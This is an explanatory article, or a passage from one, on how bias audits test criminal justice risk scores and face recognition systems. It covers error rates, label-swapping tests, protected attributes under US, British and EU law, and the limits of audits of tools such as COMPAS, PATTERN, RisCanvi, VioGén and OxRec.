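# Bias audits of AI in criminal justice: protected attributes, label-swapping tests and their causal limits

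## What a bias audit of a criminal justice system tests

A bias audit is a structured test of whether a decision-making system treats people differently by ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar characteristic. In criminal justice, these systems are mostly software that advises an official, such as a judge deciding on bail, a detective trying to identify someone from an image, or a probation officer planning supervision. Lawyers call a characteristic a protected attribute where the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment based on it. Protected attributes vary by jurisdiction. In *Bias*, a chapter on algorithms in criminal justice, Oswald and Paul mention sex, gender, age, sexual orientation, disability and race.

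Three professions use the word "bias" differently. As Oswald and Paul explain, English public lawyers mean a decision-maker's inclination to decide one way whatever the arguments on the other side. Computer scientists mean systematic error, often caused by faulty or incomplete data. Criminologists tend to think of institutions and the long-standing enforcement habits reflected in police records. An audit measures differences in a system's outputs or errors, but whether a difference amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate, legal question.

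### The systems

Risk scores are the longest-established AI tools in criminal justice. They use facts about a person, mainly criminal history and age, to estimate how likely that person is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes officials consulting these scores when making decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Much of the academic argument centres on COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

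The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American bail score, uses nine facts, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*. They include age at arrest, any pending charge, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court, but not ethnicity or sex. Four of the nine go into a score for missing court, seven into a score for a new arrest and five into a score for a new violent arrest. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, and the last becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Each locality writes its own table, the release conditions matrix, to match scores with conditions of release. The judge considers the result along with everything else and makes the final decision.

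In US federal prisons the score is called PATTERN, and it affects how soon a prisoner gets out. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists its items, which include age, criminal history and past violence, but also things a prisoner can change, such as education, drug treatment and disciplinary reports. PATTERN has four versions, because men and women each have one scale for reoffending in general and another for violence. The total on each scale puts a prisoner in a minimum, low, medium or high risk band. Prisoners with eligible offences earn ten days of credit for every thirty days of successful participation in approved programmes. Those in the two lower bands on both scales can earn five more days, so long as their risk does not rise between assessments. A man with 39 points on the general scale is low risk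 but with 40 is medium, so a single point can lose him those extra days.

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales assess people using the Offender Assessment System (OASys). The Prison Reform Trust describes it as a tool for structured professional judgement that guides the staff member's own rating and also generates predictive scores from fixed and changeable facts about the person. Staff use the results to plan sentences and decide how closely to supervise people. OASys is used on more than 1,300 people a day, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Statewatch. Statewatch calls the system AI, but McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate, say it is an actuarial framework that contains no AI. This disagreement matters little for an audit, because an auditor can test a weighted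 sum as readily as a neural network. A replacement, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, was due to take over during 2026, with parts introduced nationally from March, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025).

In a retrospective face recognition search, police have an image of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell, and want a name. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the British system, software compares the image with about 19 million custody photographs and returns possible matches. A trained operator reviews them and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to check it again and look for other evidence. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month. Live face recognition uses cameras in a public place to look for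 wanted people as they pass, and officers on the spot decide whether to stop someone. Both kinds depend on a threshold, the degree of resemblance at which the software reports a match. Oswald and Paul point out that a low threshold makes police less likely to miss a wanted person but makes the software more likely to pick out the wrong person.

Probation services in England and Wales have so far used language models for office work. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a search function that finds relevant case notes even when the wording differs or the spelling is wrong, and a transcription tool that summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026. The officer who reads a summary still makes the decision, but what the summary leaves out may affect it.

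Researchers have also tested language models on tasks much closer to the decision. For sentencing, the model reads an account of the offence and the offender and returns a sentence. For court prediction, it reads the facts of a case and returns the likely ruling. For emergency dispatch, it reads a description of a call and recommends a response, such as whether to send police. Only the researcher sees the model's answer in an experiment, but in actual use it would go to a judge, a lawyer or a dispatcher.

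### Who carries out an audit, and what they can see

An auditor's findings depend heavily on the information available to them. The agency that runs a system usually has the most: the files, scores and later histories of the people it scored. The Ministry of Justice designs the actuarial tools that the prison and probation service uses in England and Wales, and revalidates them by checking how well they predict reoffending for groups and how well they separate high-risk individuals from low-risk ones. Its analysts have excellent access, but they are evaluating their own department's work. An agency that has bought its software from a company may be worse placed. The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often not in the best position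 to identify the risks.

Some agencies hire contractors to audit their tools. US law requires a review of PATTERN every year, and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, has hired two outside consultants to do it. For the 2024 report, the prison bureau's research office supplied records on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019, in enough detail to recalculate each person's score. Such detailed access helps reviewers find mundane errors. The first annual review, which followed an independent check of the data and code, documented mistakes in scoring individual items, and the department rebuilt the tool. In a smaller check funded by the MacArthur Foundation, the research firm PRA tested the Public Safety Assessment against 4,570 local cases in South Dakota (*Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County*, 2025).

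Government laboratories can test the software itself by running it on photographs of people whose identities they already know. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to do this for the custody-photograph search. The aim was to measure accuracy and "equitability" between demographic groups in an operational setting (NPL, 2025). *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, from Science & Technology in Policing, describes NPL's test of a live system. In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes ongoing comparisons of face recognition algorithms, including how they perform on different demographic groups. Singal (2026) covers these comparisons for the trade press in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

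Even when an independent laboratory runs a test, the regulator may not hear the results promptly. The Home Office commissioned its facial recognition test in the winter of 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had learned of the problem only the week before, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has since announced, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that it will make clear that police technologies need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and will set up a watchdog to oversee their use.

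Journalists work from outside, with whatever records they can obtain. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published documents and data alongside the story so that others could redo the analysis. Reporters can also examine conduct that laboratory tests cannot measure. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey looked at how police forces argued over which version of the search they should have.

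Trade secrecy often hinders academic audits. Nguyen and colleagues note that private companies supply most of the risk tools that US state governments use, and that an expert may be able to inspect a proprietary algorithm only if a judge orders it. In one New York case, *Flores v. Stanford*, the expert witness had to work under strict confidentiality terms set by the owners of COMPAS. Language models are much easier to audit. Anyone with an account can send a public model thousands of invented cases and record its responses, without access to its inner workings or to real case files.

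### Counting errors

Most audits of real cases begin with a table like the one below. It shows 100 invented people, some of whom a risk score has flagged as high risk. Three years later, the auditor looks up who was arrested again.

| | Rearrested within three years | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

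The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 40 in 100. False positives are the 12 people whom the score flagged but the police did not rearrest. The false positive rate is their share of the 60 people who were not rearrested, or 20%. False negatives are the 10 people whom the score did not flag but the police did rearrest. The false negative rate is their share of the 40 people who were rearrested, or 25%.

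The false positive rate is the share of people who were not rearrested that the score flagged anyway. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who were not rearrested, which in the same table is 12 of 42, or 29%. This second figure measures how often a flag turns out to be wrong. Both measures are legitimate, and an audit should state which one it reports.

Base rates also depend on how the outcome is defined. For PATTERN, general recidivism means any return to federal custody or any new arrest within three years, including arrests for drink-driving but not for other traffic offences. By that definition, the National Institute of Justice gives a base rate of 46.8% for men and 31.4% for women. For violent rearrest, the rates are 18.9% and 5.5%. All of these rates count arrests, so they depend on police activity as well as the released person's behaviour. The Federal Bureau of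 Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on reconviction.

In a face recognition search, the errors concern identity. A false positive is a stranger's photograph in the results, and a false negative is a failure to return the right person's photograph when it is in the database.

### Two questions

Nearly all of an audit addresses one of two questions. The first is whether the system makes errors at different rates for real groups of people. Auditors test this with a group comparison, in which they draw up the table above for each group and compare the rates. The second is whether the decision changes when only the label changes. Auditors test this with a label swap, in which they give the system the same case twice and change only the stated or signalled attribute, for example from "a white man, aged 24" to "a Black man, aged 24".

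Comparing errors between groups requires real people, a record of each person's group, and a known outcome. A label swap needs only the ability to run the system on a case the auditor chooses. This is partly why label swaps suit language models. If a model proposes an eighteen-month sentence for a burglary, no later event will show that the sentence was wrong, so the auditor has no errors to count.

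Nguyen and colleagues trace both questions to the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees equal protection. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law's unequal effect on racial groups is relevant but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. Other decisions read the same guarantee as a requirement to treat "similarly situated" people alike. A label swap applies this idea in its strictest form, because it compares two copies of one file that differ only in the label.

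A system can pass either test and fail the other. Daniel, a hypothetical Black defendant, has three previous arrests and will not be arrested again. His town uses a crude score that flags anyone with three or more arrests. In this example, years of heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods have added one arrest to every Black defendant's record. The town's Black and white defendants are otherwise alike, and the same share of each group is later rearrested.

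The score flags Daniel. It would still flag him if his file said "white" instead of "Black" and still showed three arrests, because ethnicity is not used to calculate the score. The town therefore passes the label-swapping test. Suppose that among every 100 white defendants who will not be rearrested, 15 have three or more arrests and another 15 have exactly two. Among Black defendants who will not be rearrested, the extra arrest brings the second 15 up to three, so they are flagged too. The false positive rate is then 15% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, so the town fails the group comparison.

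So the town amends its score to subtract one arrest whenever the file gives the defendant's ethnicity as Black. The false positive rate is now 15% in both groups. The false negative rates also match, because the Black defendants who will be rearrested have the same extra arrest on file. The amended score passes the group comparison. But it fails the label swap, because Daniel's count is now two and he isn't flagged, while an identical file that gives his ethnicity as white has a count of three and is flagged.

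In the town's first score, the arrest count worked as a proxy, meaning that it carried information about a protected attribute without naming it. A postcode is the standard example, and Oswald and Paul mention neighbourhood and socioeconomic status among the inputs that can stand in imperfectly for race. Swapping the ethnicity label doesn't change a proxy, so the first score passed the test. The amended score failed because it uses ethnicity, in a way that happens to favour Daniel. An auditor with only the swap result would know that ethnicity affects the decision and in which direction, but could not tell whether deleting it from the formula would make the town's errors more or less equal.

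## Which attributes audits examine, and how people are assigned to groups

Auditors first choose which groups to compare. Equality laws list many attributes, but most audits of criminal justice tools cover only two or three, often ethnicity, sex or age. Auditors seldom test religion, disability, sexual orientation or social class, largely because agencies rarely record them.

### What the law protects

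The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds police, courts and prisons, but judges apply it more strictly to some attributes than to others. Under the test called strict scrutiny, a government that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and must draw the distinction as narrowly as that reason allows. Distinctions by sex face an intermediate test, which requires an important aim and a close fit between the aim and the distinction. For age, disability and wealth, a rational reason is usually enough.

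These tests apply to deliberate distinctions, and under *Washington v. Davis* an unequal effect does not by itself violate equal protection. Claims of unequal treatment are also hard to prove. Nguyen and colleagues cite *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), in which the Supreme Court required a defendant alleging racial bias to show that prosecutors had not charged similarly situated people of another race. They also found state regulations that list the facts a risk tool may use, including age and sex, and conflicting policies on which demographic facts are acceptable.

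Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most police forces. The Justice Department's regulations extended this to practices that fall more heavily on one group without good justification, even if nobody intended that effect ("disparate impact"). Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private citizens have been unable to sue over disparate impact under these regulations, so enforcement has depended on the government. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department deleted the provisions from its regulations. A group comparison that finds unequal errors therefore counts for less in federal law than it did, although some states have their own rules.

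The First Step Act of 2018 sets a more specific duty for federal prisons. The yearly review of their risk score, PATTERN, must look for unwarranted differences in reoffending between demographic groups with the same risk classification. Reviewers call this racial and ethnic neutrality. It means checking, for example, whether Black and white prisoners in the "low" band reoffend equally often. A score could meet that standard and still wrongly flag one group more often than the other.

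Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. The Act also forbids indirect discrimination. A rule that applies to everyone is unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

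Under the Act's public sector equality duty, public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live face recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The duty does not cover judges when they decide cases. The Act's ban on age discrimination by public bodies protects only adults, so it does not protect children assessed by tools used in youth justice.

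In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most organisations, while the Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and other authorities when they deal with crime. Both set stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation. The directive allows authorities to process such data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, and it forbids profiling that uses these data to discriminate.

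| Attribute | US equal protection | Britain's Equality Act | EU special category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity or race | Strict test | Protected | Yes |
| Religion | Strict test | Protected | Yes |
| Nationality | Strict test for most state laws, lenient for federal ones | Protected as part of race | No |
| Sex | Intermediate test | Protected | No |
| Age | Lenient test | Protected, with limits for children | No |
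| Disability | Lenient test, but federal statutes add protection | Protected | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Supreme Court has not settled the test | Protected | Yes |
| Socioeconomic status | Lenient test | Not protected | No |

Strict data rules can hinder audits, because an agency that does not record ethnicity cannot compare its errors between ethnic groups. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only if no other data would suffice and they limit access and storage.

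The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Tools that only contribute to such a judgement count as high-risk, with duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this type.

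Older public systems have longer to comply with the EU AI Act. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate examines OxRec, a reoffending score used by the probation service. It classes OxRec as high-risk rather than banned because a probation officer makes the final estimate, although at first sight the tool fits the definition of a banned one. Most duties would apply to OxRec from 2 August 2030 because it was already in use. The probation service had argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, discusses where the Act draws the line between AI and ordinary statistics. The inspectorate places three scores for sex offenders outside the Act because people, not a computer fitting data, devised their rules, although officers use them in much the same way as OxRec.

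### The audits and their comparisons

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breach of sentence (such as not returning from leave), general reoffending and violent reoffending. A short version uses 10 facts to rate a prisoner as low or high risk. The full version uses 43 and adds a medium rating. The Catalan authorities supplied prison records and the tool's source code for Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024).

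Police in most of Spain use VioGén to rate the danger to a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers record which of 35 warning signs are present, and the software adds up the weights of those signs and assigns one of five risk levels. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, asked for the system's data but never received it, so it used public court records of women killed by their partners.

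In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their own models rather than studying a deployed system. The models predicted crime rates in Bristol's wards (electoral districts), and the researchers compared the errors by each ward's ethnic and religious make-up.

The table sets these audits beside the American investigations of COMPAS and PATTERN and shows the main comparisons in each.

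| Audit | System | Ethnicity | Sex | Age | Nationality | Religion | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | COMPAS | Black and white defendants | Adjusted for | Adjusted for | – | – | – |
| National Institute of Justice | PATTERN | Several groups | Separate scales | – | – | – | – |
| Dribia Data Research | RisCanvi | – | Women and men | Under 30, and 30 or over | Foreign and Spanish | – | – |
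| Eticas | VioGén | – | Women only | Up to 54, and 55 or over | Foreign and Spanish | – | Interviews |
| *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* | OxRec | Check for proxies | – | – | Check for proxies | – | Income and neighbourhood, as proxies |
| Bo and colleagues | Research models | Ward shares | – | – | – | Ward shares | – |

None of these audits compares errors by disability or sexual orientation. Research that looks beyond a single tool has similar gaps. *Report on the relevance of gender and other sensitive characteristics* (Tsvetilova, 2025) surveys evidence of bias in criminal proceedings for FAIR-PReSONS, an EU-funded project to build a fairer tool for predicting reoffending. It has chapters on gender, race, ethnicity, age, religion and disability, but none on nationality, sexual orientation or class.

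### Ethnicity and nationality

American audits usually include ethnicity, because police and courts there record it and because the dispute over COMPAS was about race. Agencies in continental Europe often don't record it, so auditors use nationality instead, which is a poor substitute. In Dribia's comparison, French and Moroccan prisoners are both "foreign", while a Roma prisoner with a Spanish passport is "Spanish".

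Nationality is also an input to RisCanvi. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, every assessment includes age, gender, whether the prisoner is Spanish or foreign, and whether they have been convicted or are awaiting trial.

Dribia Data Research divided the error rate of one group by that of the other and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable. For the short version it compared false negative rates, because a prisoner wrongly rated low may never receive the full assessment. For the full version it compared false positive rates. These are the differences it reported:

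| Groups compared | Short version: risks missed | Full version: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | Self-harm 1.34; general reoffending 0.62 | No significant difference |
| Foreign relative to Spanish | Self-harm 1.12; general reoffending 1.90; violent reoffending 1.25 | Breach of sentence 0.72; self-harm 0.50; general reoffending 0.56 |
| Under 30 relative to older | Self-harm 1.27; general reoffending 1.13 | Violence in prison 1.16; general reoffending 1.20; violent reoffending 1.12; self-harm 0.81; breach of sentence 0.83 |

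Dribia concluded that the full version had no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality. Yet among prisoners who did not reoffend, the full version rated foreigners high-risk only 0.56 times as often as Spaniards, a ratio well outside Dribia's acceptable range. Dribia had defined bias as a significantly higher error rate for the "protected" group, which it took to be foreigners, so a higher rate for Spaniards did not count. Under a law that protects people of every nationality, such as Britain's Equality Act, an auditor would have to consider a higher error rate for either group.

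The figures for reoffending also have a weaker basis than those for conduct in prison. Dribia produced them by applying the current formulas retrospectively to a file of 3,562 records on people released in 2015. Deportation may distort them further. A foreigner removed from Spain after release is unlikely to return to a Catalan prison, so the file could show no reoffending even if that person reoffended elsewhere.

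Another audit of RisCanvi, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, was more critical. Eticas conducted it as an outside audit with Irídia, a human rights group. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that the audit used interviews and public data on about 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, and found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose university team developed RisCanvi, replied that the tool had changed considerably since then. The two audits do not necessarily conflict, because a tool can predict badly for everyone without predicting worse for one group.

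For VioGén, Eticas examined 126 women who had reported violence to the police and were later killed. Of these, 55 (44%) had received protection after reporting, and the shares were similar for Spanish women (34 of 80, or 43%) and foreign women (21 of 46, or 46%).

But this comparison of scores leaves out everyone who never made a report, including 347 of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Interviews with 31 survivors suggest how nationality might affect whether a report gets made. One migrant woman said that police in her city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. An undocumented woman also takes a risk by reporting, because under Spanish law she can regularise her stay if a court confirms the violence but faces deportation proceedings if it does not.

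OxRec's original formula, fitted to data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, included migration background. Dutch probation left this attribute out to avoid a direct distinction by ethnicity. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, it did so by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Swapping the migration background label would therefore not change anyone's score.

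The other weights stayed the same, however, even though the developers had calculated them with migration background in the formula. The inspectorate says the service should have retrained the model without that input. Retraining could improve the predictions, but it could also give more weight to facts correlated with migration background, such as neighbourhood, so an auditor would need to check for proxies again.

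### Sex and age

Almost every large audit can compare men and women, since nearly all agencies record sex. Many tools also explicitly take sex into account, as PATTERN does with its separate scales for men and women. The usual justification is accuracy. Men reoffend more often than women, so a formula that ignored sex would tend to overstate the risk of a woman with the same record as a man.

Eric Loomis challenged this practice in Wisconsin. In 2013 police found him driving a car that had been used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to charges that included fleeing an officer. The judge saw that COMPAS had rated him high-risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the tool's secrecy and its use of gender violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

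In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It accepted that including gender made the tool more accurate, and found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in choosing the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS as long as the tool came with written warnings about its limits and was not the deciding factor. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Because Loomis had not claimed an equal protection violation, the Wisconsin court never applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for distinctions by sex.

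A label swap would show that this type of tool treats men and women differently, as its designers intended. An auditor would still want to know how large the difference is and whether it makes errors more or less equal between the two groups.

The direction of any human bias is also uncertain. Tsvetilova describes two rival theories about sentencing. The "chivalry" hypothesis predicts leniency towards women because officials see them as mothers or as too weak for violence. The "evil woman" hypothesis predicts harsher treatment for women whose violent crimes break with that image. If each holds for different offences, an audit that pools all offences might find no difference.

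The consequences of an error also depend on what the tool predicts, and a ratio of false negative rates doesn't capture this. RisCanvi's short version missed self-harm more often among women than men, and a woman wrongly rated low risk might not get help. It missed reoffending more often among men, but such an error might get a man easier conditions.

Age is even more widely accepted as an input, because younger people reoffend more. Audits commonly reduce it to two bands. Dribia divides prisoners at age 30, which groups 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds and could miss errors concentrated among the youngest. In the VioGén audit, 5 of 14 women aged 55 or over had received protection (36%), compared with 50 of 111 younger women (45%). If one more of the older women had received it, their figure would have been 43%.

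### Religion, disability and sexual orientation

In most countries, equality law treats religion much like ethnicity, but few audits cover it because the police seldom record it. Auditors sometimes use local averages instead, as Bo and colleagues did in Bristol. For each religion and ethnic group, they labelled a ward "high" if the group's share of residents was above the midpoint between the lowest and highest ward shares, and "low" otherwise. One of their models had an average error of 3.5 crimes per 1,000 people, but its errors differed by 14.5 between wards with high and low shares of Chinese residents.

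These figures describe places and do not show how a system treats any individual. If the Chinese share of ward populations ranged from 0% to 12%, a ward with 7% would count as "high" even though 93% of its residents were not Chinese. Large errors there might have nothing to do with the Chinese residents.

Disability raises a different problem because some conditions may affect the outcome a tool predicts. The original OxRec gave people with a severe mental disorder, such as psychosis, a higher score. The Dutch version treats everyone as if they had no such disorder, and officers cannot enter one. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* finds that the estimates for people who do have one are therefore too low. A low estimate might spare someone a harsher recommendation, but it might also hide a need for treatment.

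Sexual orientation is the hardest of the three to study with real records. Agencies rarely have a reason to ask about it, many people would not want to tell the police, and data protection law discourages collecting it. A label swap avoids these obstacles, so tests of language models can cover far more attributes than audits of real cases. JudiFair, a test based on court cases, has 65 labels.

### Income, housing and neighbourhood

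Socioeconomic status has weak legal protection. Britain's Equality Act does not include it among the nine protected characteristics, though a separate section requires certain public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage when making strategic decisions. Scotland brought that duty into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further and prohibits discrimination based on "social origin" or "property".

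Risk tools often give people higher scores for being poor. On RisCanvi's short scale for violence in prison, a lack of money adds two points, and the threshold for high risk is five. An auditor who looks only at protected attributes might never check how often such a tool wrongly flags poor prisoners.

In the Netherlands, the main argument has been over whether class is a proxy for ethnicity. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The minister replied that the score selected people by socioeconomic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin. The minister did not answer the objection, since socioeconomic status can be a proxy for ethnicity.

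The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them only if they substantially improve the tool, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* concludes that the probation service had not met these conditions. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The inspectorate reasoned that an input with so little influence probably does not improve the predictions much. In answer to a parliamentary question, the government said that OxRec makes no direct distinction by race or ethnicity, but noted the inspectorate's finding that the two inputs may discriminate indirectly (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

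The inspectorate found a risk of discrimination in the inputs, but it had no error rates for different ethnic groups. The probation service had taken no steps to measure discrimination since van Dijck's warning. The inspectorate also found mistakes in how the service had built and adapted OxRec. It estimated from computer simulations that these mistakes put about 21% of people in the wrong band for general reoffending, roughly two-thirds of them in a band that was too low. Nobody knows whether the mistakes affected some ethnic groups more than others. Probation officers were using the tool more than 43,500 times a year. The service has since stopped using OxRec, and the government intends to bring it back once it is repaired.

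### How a person gets a label

The same person can belong to different groups in different records. Police in England and Wales may hold both the ethnicity a person chose from a census-based list and an officer's visual judgement, which uses about six broad categories. The officer's judgement is more useful for studying how officers react to appearance, while the person's own answer is better for finding out whether people who identify with a community experience more errors. An audit should state which record it used, because a man who describes himself as mixed-race may be "Black" in the officer's record.

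Categories also change. US government forms long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white, until a 2024 revision of the federal standards gave them their own category. An audit of older records therefore cannot separate them from others recorded as white. The category "Asian" is also broad and may combine people of Pakistani and Chinese origin whose experiences of policing have little in common.

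Where no record exists, an auditor can estimate ethnicity from a person's name and address. A common American method starts with the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. A man with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 1,000 of its white residents. The method gives a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for white, so the estimated probability that he is Black is 0.6 ÷ 2.2, or 27%. If he lived in an area where those two residence figures were swapped, the estimate would be 86%.

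Wrong labels usually make a difference between groups look smaller than it is. Take two groups of equal size with false positive rates of 30% and 15%, and suppose that 20% of the people labelled as belonging to each group really belong to the other. If these mistakes are random, the auditor will measure rates of 27% and 18%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9. The error in the measured gap is harder to predict when the labels come from addresses and the risk score also uses neighbourhood, because the people most likely to be mislabelled live in areas where their own group is rare, and those areas also affect their scores.

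### Missing records and small groups

When many records lack a label, the results for the rest may be misleading. For example, an audit might include 100 Muslim defendants who were not rearrested, with religion recorded for only 60 of them. If the score flagged 12 of those 60, the measured false positive rate is 20%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if the score flagged none of the other 40, to 52%, if it flagged all of them. The auditor can narrow this range only by assuming that people who withheld their religion resemble those who gave it. That assumption may not hold, because a person who distrusts the police may be less willing to answer and may also have a longer arrest record.

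Comparing one attribute at a time can also hide a large difference. In this invented example, each cell shows how many people the score wrongly flagged out of 100 who were not rearrested.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Total | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

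The score has a false positive rate of 20% for Black people, white people, men and women, so it passes separate comparisons by ethnicity and sex. Yet it wrongly flags Black men three times as often as white men, and white women three times as often as Black women. Bo and colleagues tested combinations of ethnicity and religion, and likewise warn that checking a single attribute can miss harm to vulnerable groups.

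Real audits seldom have 100 people in every cell. Women make up about 5% of prisoners in the average Council of Europe country, according to figures cited by Tsvetilova. At that share, 10,000 people released from prison would include 500 women. If 10% of them are Black, there are 50 Black women, and if 30% of those are rearrested, 35 are not. If the score wrongly flagged 7 of those 35, the measured false positive rate would be 20%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 36%. If another group's rate were 20%, the data would be consistent with a rate for Black women of half that or nearly double.

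The false negative rate would depend on only 15 people. Dribia Data Research left out any comparison in which a group had fewer than 30 reoffenders, and under that rule this audit would have no false negative rate for Black women. Eticas, by contrast, drew a conclusion from a small group in its audit of VioGén. It reported that 48 of 100 murdered women with children had received protection, compared with only 6 of 21 (29%) without children, and concluded that the system systematically gave women without children lower risk scores.

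That conclusion is too strong. The gap would have disappeared if four more of the 21 women had received protection, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if having children had no effect. Eticas also had no access to the women's scores and knew only whether they had received protection, which depended partly on a judge. None of the 13 indicators in VioGén's homicide scale records whether a woman has children.

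Groups shrink quickly as auditors add attributes. Eight attributes with two values each produce 256 combinations, so a file of 10,000 people averages about 39 per combination. Auditors can combine several years of records to enlarge the groups, but the tool or police practice may have changed during those years. If auditors publish the counts and confidence intervals for small groups, readers can distinguish a finding of equal treatment from a lack of data.

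## Comparing risk scores between groups

An auditor comparing a risk score's errors between groups has to decide which people to include, how long to follow them, what counts as reoffending and which scores count as a flag. Each decision can change the result, so a careful auditor makes them all before looking at any group's error rates.

### Setting up the comparison

The cohort is the set of people whose scores and later records the auditor examines. It should include only people who had a chance to reoffend. This is difficult for bail scores because nobody knows what a defendant jailed until trial would have done if released. An audit of released defendants covers only those judges considered safe enough to release. If judges are stricter with one group, the members they release may be lower-risk than their scores indicate, and error rates may differ between groups for that reason.

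For its review of PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice began with people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It excluded anyone whom another authority had asked the prison to hold, and anyone known to have died within three years. The first exclusion reduces the kind of distortion that deportation may have caused in Dribia's audit of RisCanvi. The reviewers then dropped 2,424 of the remaining 42,717 people because their first prison assessment followed older rules. Most of those dropped had entered prison before September 2006, so the final cohort of 40,293 contains few people who had served very long sentences.

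Everyone in the cohort needs the same follow-up period, because more people reoffend as time passes. Among the men in the PATTERN cohort, 28.5% reoffended within one year, 39.8% within two and 46.8% within three.

The cut-off should be a score at which officials start to treat people differently. For PATTERN, this is the line between the low and medium bands, which affects who can earn extra credit.

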